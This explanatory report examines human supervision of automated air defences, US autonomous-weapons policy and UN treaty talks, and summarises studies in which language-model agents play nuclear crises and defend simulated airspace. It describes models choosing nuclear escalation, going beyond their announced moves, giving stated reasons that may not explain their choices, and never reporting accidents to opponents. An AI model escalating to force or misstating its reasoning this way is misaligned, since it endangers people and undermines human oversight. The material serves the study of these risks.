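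Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. The directive exempts "operator-supervised" weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people. The automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot appear to fit this description. The exemption makes sense for a gun that has six seconds to stop a missile, but it also removes a layer of review from the kind of weapon that has repeatedly hit the wrong aircraft. Even a weapon meant only for equipment can kill people if it misidentifies a crewed jet as a missile.

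To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must let its operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". They may have only seconds to do so. The missiles that killed Lieutenant White hit his jet less than ten seconds after he saw them launch. Participants in the surveys had about as long to judge one still picture, with nothing else to do. A stop button formally meets the directive's definition, but neither experiment tested whether a person would notice in time that it was needed.

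Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements. Testers must try them in realistic conditions, and the services must certify that operators are trained. Displays must show the system's status and make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself. Good displays would have helped when an order to ready a Patriot launcher caused it to fire, and when Gettysburg's crew did not know that their IFF was failing. The cadets' results give some support to the training requirement and suggest that trained operators would use accurate information about a system's test performance.

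The directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken engagements and no minimum time for a decision. It leaves a Pentagon official to set the thresholds for risk and reliability. Outsiders have little way to judge how the rules work, because the Pentagon has revealed very little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

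### Changes to the directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is meant to speed up the military's use of AI. It also calls for systems that are reliable and "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor and correct them. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no updated text appears to have become public by early December.

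A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to warn about a rapid revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement (Gallego, 2026). Shorter testing would be a particular problem for human supervision, because the experiments leave so much about it unknown.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would keep a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would check reliability. The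 bill, which had not yet reached the Senate floor, does not define human judgement, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The repository may be the most useful of these provisions because it would count both the mistaken shots that a supervisor stopped and those that nobody stopped. Calculating how often supervision works requires both figures.

### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

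The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. The declaration, which is not legally binding, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The West Point study is encouraging about training but does not show which kind works. Even the cadets followed about one in twelve pieces of wrong advice, under easier conditions than a crew would face.

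The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. In its draft of May 2025, the group asked states to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This covers more than training, since changes to displays, procedures and crew sizes could also qualify. But the phrase "as much as possible" sets no minimum standard.

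The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft by experts, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Many air defences already in service can do this, so an agreement based on the draft could cover them as well as future weapons.

The number of states willing to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during the experts' session in March 2026, according to the peace organisation WILPF. The chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, nevertheless said that states would realistically miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement (Al-Monitor, 2026). On 4 September the group adopted its final report by consensus. It had agreed on a set of elements "without prejudging" whether they would become law, according to a United Nations transcript.

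The treaty's next Review Conference, which states had scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, had the power to open negotiations on a binding protocol. Negotiations can also begin without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, explains that any member state can propose a protocol, and that a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of members, at least 65, agree. More than 65 states voiced support in March, but those statements were not formal votes, and a conference may not produce a treaty that the main military powers will join.

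### Has human control become nominal?

Bode and Watts think that human control of air defences has become "meaningless" in some situations. They studied the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined shootdowns involving four of them. In their view, designers have handed one task after another to the machine, leaving operators only the impossibly hard job of supervising a system that works too fast and is too complicated for them to question. Dozens of countries use such systems without much objection, so this reduced role has come to seem normal, and Bode and Watts think diplomats at the UN talks risk accepting it as adequate control without noticing.

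Bode and Watts propose that a treaty should require three things of anyone who supervises a weapon:

- an understanding of how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses
- enough knowledge of the situation around it
- the ability to examine the machine's choice critically instead of trusting it

Operators should also be able to abort an attack. These conditions require more than a stop button, and they correspond closely to what went wrong in the shootdowns. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado did not know how loosely the Army had set the criteria for identifying a missile, lacked a wider air picture and had learned to trust the system. Bode and Watts add that training is necessary but cannot make up for a role that is too hard.

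Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita agree that a person in the loop cannot prevent every accident, but they are more hopeful and describe automation bias as manageable. They recommend minimum standards of user knowledge, consistent design and regular reviews of procedures. Their best evidence is the contrast between the Army's Patriot crews and the Navy's Aegis crews. But their own case studies also show the limits of this approach. Even highly trained airline pilots have made mistakes because of a confusing interface, and the crew of the Vincennes made mistakes using a system that left them in control.

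Both sides rely on selected cases. Bode and Watts examined failures, so they would find few supervisors who caught the machine's mistakes. Some did, such as the officers at two Patriot batteries in 2003 who reportedly held fire on false missile tracks. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita have no error rates to show that the Navy's approach is safer.

The experiments fit a position between the two. People with a picture to check and a few seconds to look at it rejected most of the wrong advice, so human supervision can catch mistakes. But the cadets' advantage came in rounds where they could see the evidence. An operator who has only the computer's label, or no time to look beyond it, has little basis for questioning it, however good the training. Human control over Phalanx in its last few seconds is therefore nominal. When a ship has tracked an aircraft for several minutes, the crew can have real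 control if it has a second source of information and uses it.

Armed forces could measure how often crews catch the machine's mistakes by slipping wrong labels into long simulator watches, without telling the crew when. They could count how many wrong labels the crew refuses and how many real attacks it misses as a result. NORAD's experience in 1979 is a good reason to keep such tests off live equipment.

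## AI models tested as defenders in simulated crises and computer networks

Some researchers have also let a machine make the supervisor's judgements. They connect a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers in words) to a simulated crisis and let it choose actions each turn. A model used this way is called an agent.

The Patriot software of 2003 applied fixed limits, and nobody could tell it in plain language which missiles Iraq owned. A language model can take in such information, and its operators can also write its rules of engagement in plain language. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten such rules for an agent guarding a simulated checkpoint. Two of them require the agent to identify unknown vehicles before escalating and to keep watching if their intent is unclear.

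But an agent depends on the information that people and sensors provide. If nobody reports that IFF has failed, the agent is in the same position as the crew of Gettysburg. The reasons an agent gives for a choice also may not be what produced it. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put each question to eight models five times and asked for a short reason with every answer. On 24% of the crisis questions, a model picked a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Only the order of the options had changed between runs, so the stated reasons cannot fully explain the choices.

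### Crisis simulations since 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues gave this research its present form in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each run, a single model played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, with violence at 28. Scores were above zero from the first day, and no model brought them down significantly over the two weeks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 later models.

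*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a game in which models led two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Age of LLM* (2026), models fought each other in a strategy game that hid part of each side's position from the other.

| | Trials | Models | Options | How often they chose force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 150 simulations | 5 | 27 actions | From a peaceful start, four models: violence in 0–2.6% of actions, nuclear strikes in 0–0.2%. A fifth, without safety training: nuclear strikes in 7% |
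| Payne | 21 games, 329 turns | 3 | 30 steps, from surrender to all-out nuclear war | 20 of 21 games reached "tactical nuclear use" or a higher step |
| Jensen and colleagues | About 380,000 answers, including other nuclear topics | 8 | 5 on crisis questions | Nuclear threat or use in 8–23% of crisis answers, depending on the model; actual use in under 2% |
| *Age of LLM* | 54 matches | 15 | Military, diplomatic and nuclear moves | 46 matches ended with a nuclear launch |

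Payne's figure of 20 games out of 21 and the benchmark's 2% measure different things. Payne counts a game if either side ever chose "Limited Nuclear Use" or any higher step. Two of the higher steps are threats against cities, so a game can count because of a threat alone. Games also contained about 31 choices each on average, any one of which could make the game count. Of about 650 choices in all, Payne lists 28 at this level that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the share would be only about 11%.

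The 2% is also less reassuring than it looks. If a model has a 2% chance of choosing a nuclear strike at each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one strike in 31 decisions is

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

Real decisions in a crisis depend on one another, so this is only a rough guide.

### What the rules and the instructions contributed

These models may have chosen force because the games rewarded it, rather than from a general preference for it. In Payne's game, whichever side chooses the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins. A concession therefore loses ground against any opponent who does not concede at least as much. The models never chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming", but under these rules their choices are weak evidence that they are generally unwilling to back down.

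The instructions also encouraged the use of force. In one scenario, Payne told both leaders that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear first strike and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of one such game, the only time a model did so deliberately. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same warning in another game, began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It said that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. The duty officers who dismissed false nuclear warnings during the Cold War reasoned in a similar way. The instructions therefore don't fully explain the models' choices, though these are single games against different opponents.

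GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. Its highest step was typically the forward deployment of nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and a threat to destroy cities, or something close to it, in games with one. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation had randomly escalated a milder choice.

Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, some of them about national survival, so the deadline alone may not explain the effect. In earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, however, GPT-5.2 held back even in the first-strike scenario, which suggests that the deadline did matter. Unlike a missile crew under time pressure, the models had no less time to think, but whichever side was behind at the deadline lost, which gave that side a reason to act before then.

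In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The models described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, and at first set their own goals. They avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson changed a single instruction, telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's set-up mattered.

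*Age of LLM* also attributes its many launches largely to its rules, which made a nuclear strike a good way to win. In each of the 46 nuclear matches, only the winner launched, and only once. The loser never saw a launch coming, so it could not have misread one.

The benchmark offers a cleaner comparison because Jensen and colleagues changed one feature of a question at a time. When they added that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear answers rose significantly for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points. Changing the country that the model was advising had a larger effect. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

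Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use nuclear weapons in the benchmark, while its predecessor reached Payne's nuclear threshold in 12 of its 14 games. Changes between versions could explain some of the difference, but the rules of Payne's game probably explain more.

### Accidents and human experts

Payne's game also tested whether models misread each other's moves. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level move, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the affected side was told that this was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling their opponents about accidents, but none ever did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

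Payne compares this to the human habit of explaining other people's actions by their character. But the assumption was often reasonable. At the higher levels, Claude went further than it had announced in 60–70% of its moves, far more often than accidents could explain, so an opponent who assumed that such a move was intentional would usually have been right. The opponent would have misread the moves that were accidents, and in those cases an explanation might have calmed the crisis.

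Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). Teams of national security experts played through a simulated crisis between the United States and China, first setting rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained, then told every team that it had not performed as intended. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. This is better evidence that models' decisions differ from people's than a game played only by models, but the models tested are now several generations old.

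### Intruders, birds and false reports

A simulated air defence involves decisions closer to those of a missile crew. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) had four defenders protect an area from two or four intruders for 40 seconds at a time. Language models chose the tasks on both sides, and conventional software did the steering. In the main experiment of 900 episodes, Ullah and colleagues compared three ways of organising the defence and degraded the defenders' information in several ways.

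With reliable reports or ordinary communication problems, intruders got through in 32% of episodes when one model commanded all the defenders, but in only 15% when each defender's model bid for tasks and a fixed procedure settled conflicts. When one defender sent false positions, the single commander's failure rate rose by 12 percentage points, while the bidding team's changed by no more than five. Both arrangements used the same cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so how the defenders were organised made a difference.

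In a smaller experiment, the researchers added birds and civilian drones and gave the models a picture of every object. A defender that hit anything was lost, so the harm from false alarms could be measured. Over five episodes, each team using the cheap model lost three to five defenders to harmless objects, while teams using a more capable model lost none.

The researchers then disguised intruders as birds, using pictures of real drones built from stuffed birds, with some mechanical parts still visible. The better model gave up pursuing intruders in 59–61% of its decisions, up from 1–16% without the disguise. It was misreading the situation, and adding one sentence to the instructions to warn of such disguises cut the rate to 0–25%. The same warning could make a model more suspicious of real birds, so a defender would need to know how often the model mistakes drones for birds and birds for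 drones before relying on it.

The researchers made the defenders' task easier by stopping the simulated clock while a model answered, which took a median of two seconds. An incoming missile flying at the speed of the Silkworm that Iraq fired in 1991 would cover about 600 metres in that time.

### Changes that lowered escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera's peaceful scenario with simple changes, running each version ten times. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

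| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness in the model's answers | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to write down how to balance goals against risk before acting | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to write down ways to de-escalate before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Telling the model what to think about was more effective than giving it general knowledge. The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear strikes. Judging by the published average, about six had occurred across the ten unmodified runs.

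Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but their results support a narrower claim. Nobody had attacked anyone when their scenario began, so the experiment mainly measured unnecessary force. It did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. An agent told to look for ways to de-escalate might also respond too weakly to a real invasion.

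Limiting what a model may decide can also help. When Ullah and colleagues let the cheap model drop an intruder from its list instead of only lowering its priority, intruders got through 38 percentage points more often. The more capable model did no worse when allowed to drop intruders than the cheap model did when it could only lower their priority.

### Whether a game predicts behaviour in service

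Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames can expose failures in language models but cannot show that the models are safe to use. Matlin wants a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check, before such a game influences military planning. A model may generate both a player's actions and their results, so escalation introduced in the results can look like the player's doing. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the daily account of events, whichever model was playing. Payne avoided this problem by calculating results with fixed rules, but those rules favoured the more aggressive side.

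Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, raises a different objection, that even a model that copied human decisions would not capture how strange people are. This is a good reason not to use the games to predict what a president would do, but it matters less for finding out what the model itself would recommend.

The researchers accept much of this. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. Jensen and colleagues write that a deployed model, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently and needs its own tests. League and Dawson want games that change one variable at a time and are run often enough for statistical analysis. Payne adds that nobody proposes letting models decide on nuclear war, but they may influence the people who make that decision.

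A failure in a game deserves more weight than a success. If a model mistakes a drone for a bird once, engineers know the error is possible and can look for its cause. Twenty games without a failure show much less, because a new deadline or one added goal may change the outcome.

### When security software attacks a harmless file

Automated defences have run on computer networks for decades, and most use fixed criteria. An antivirus program compares files with patterns taken from known malware (malicious software) and can delete or isolate a match without human approval.

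On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee sent its customers a routine update. On computers running a common version of Windows XP, a new virus pattern in the update matched svchost.exe, a harmless file that Windows needs to run many basic services. The software removed or quarantined the file, and affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

McAfee withdrew the update and issued a corrected one the same day. But computers without a network connection could not download it, so technicians had to repair many by hand. The Associated Press reported that 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's medical school had crashed, and that some Rhode Island hospitals had stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

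The mistake resembles the one that destroyed the Tornado, in that a harmless object met criteria meant for a dangerous one and the defence acted at once. The main difference was scale, since a wrong label on a radar track endangers one aircraft, while this wrong pattern disabled thousands of computers within hours because every computer with the same version of Windows had the same file.

McAfee blamed a change in its testing procedures. It promised extra tests for updates that affect critical system files, and a list of those files to protect them from false alarms. The list is a useful second check because it does not depend on the pattern that caused the mistake. Sending an update to a few customers first would also limit the damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Like McAfee, CrowdStrike had sent the update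 to everyone at once, though its software had not mistaken a harmless file for malware. It then introduced staged releases.

### Teaching a defence to count its false alarms

Newer defences learn from experience in simulated networks. They can inspect a computer, remove a suspicious program or restore the whole machine from a clean copy. An agent that loses points only when an attacker succeeds will learn to restore machines constantly, because it loses no points for interrupting people's work.

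In CAGE Challenge 4, a 2024 competition organised by defence researchers from five allied countries, teams lost points when simulated employees on the network could not work or reach a service, even if the defence itself had caused the interruption. The employees' ordinary activity sometimes set off false alarms, and restoring a machine put it out of use for several turns.

A single score may still not show whether a defence overreacts or reacts too late. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh et al., 2024), which describes agents trained for the competition, therefore reports false alarms separately. The simulation allows a fair comparison between agents, but a hospital or power company would have to set its own penalties.

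Those penalties should vary within a network, too. If leaving an intruder on an office laptop does 99 times as much harm as disconnecting the laptop for an hour, the defence should disconnect it whenever the chance of an intrusion exceeds 1%, by the same formula as for firing a missile. If an hour without a hospital's medication server is as harmful as leaving an intruder on it, the threshold for that server is 50%, so an agent that uses one threshold for both machines will get at least one of them badly wrong.

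### Automatic counterattack

A defence that strikes back can harm people outside its own network. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Wired magazine that the agency was developing a programme called MonsterMind. He said it would look for signs of a foreign cyberattack in internet traffic, block the attack and be able to fire back without human involvement. The NSA declined to comment. Snowden's account remains the main public evidence for the programme, and does not establish that the agency ever counterattacked automatically.

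The danger comes from the way attackers hide. Suppose that someone in one country takes control of a hospital's computer in a second country and uses it to attack a power company in a third:

1. The power company's defence sees hostile traffic coming from the hospital's address.
2. It correctly classifies the traffic as an attack.
3. It identifies the hospital's computer as the attacker and disables it.
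4. The real attacker switches to another captured computer.

The defence correctly detects an attack but misidentifies the attacker, so a more accurate detector would not help. An internet address is poor evidence of who is responsible, and in some kinds of attack the sender can forge it, so the defence may strike a computer that had no part in the attack.

An attacker can also choose who is hit by the counterattack. Snowden gave the example of someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia, which would lead the United States to hit a Russian hospital in response. If Russia had a similar system, it might retaliate automatically, and the two governments could end up in a conflict that neither had chosen.

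Blocking the traffic is much safer than counterattacking. It can cut off an innocent user whose address an attacker is using, but the defender can restore the connection within seconds. Blocking also removes most of the need to hurry. Once the power company has stopped the attack, investigators can take days to trace it through the hospital, and a person can decide whether a counterattack is justified.
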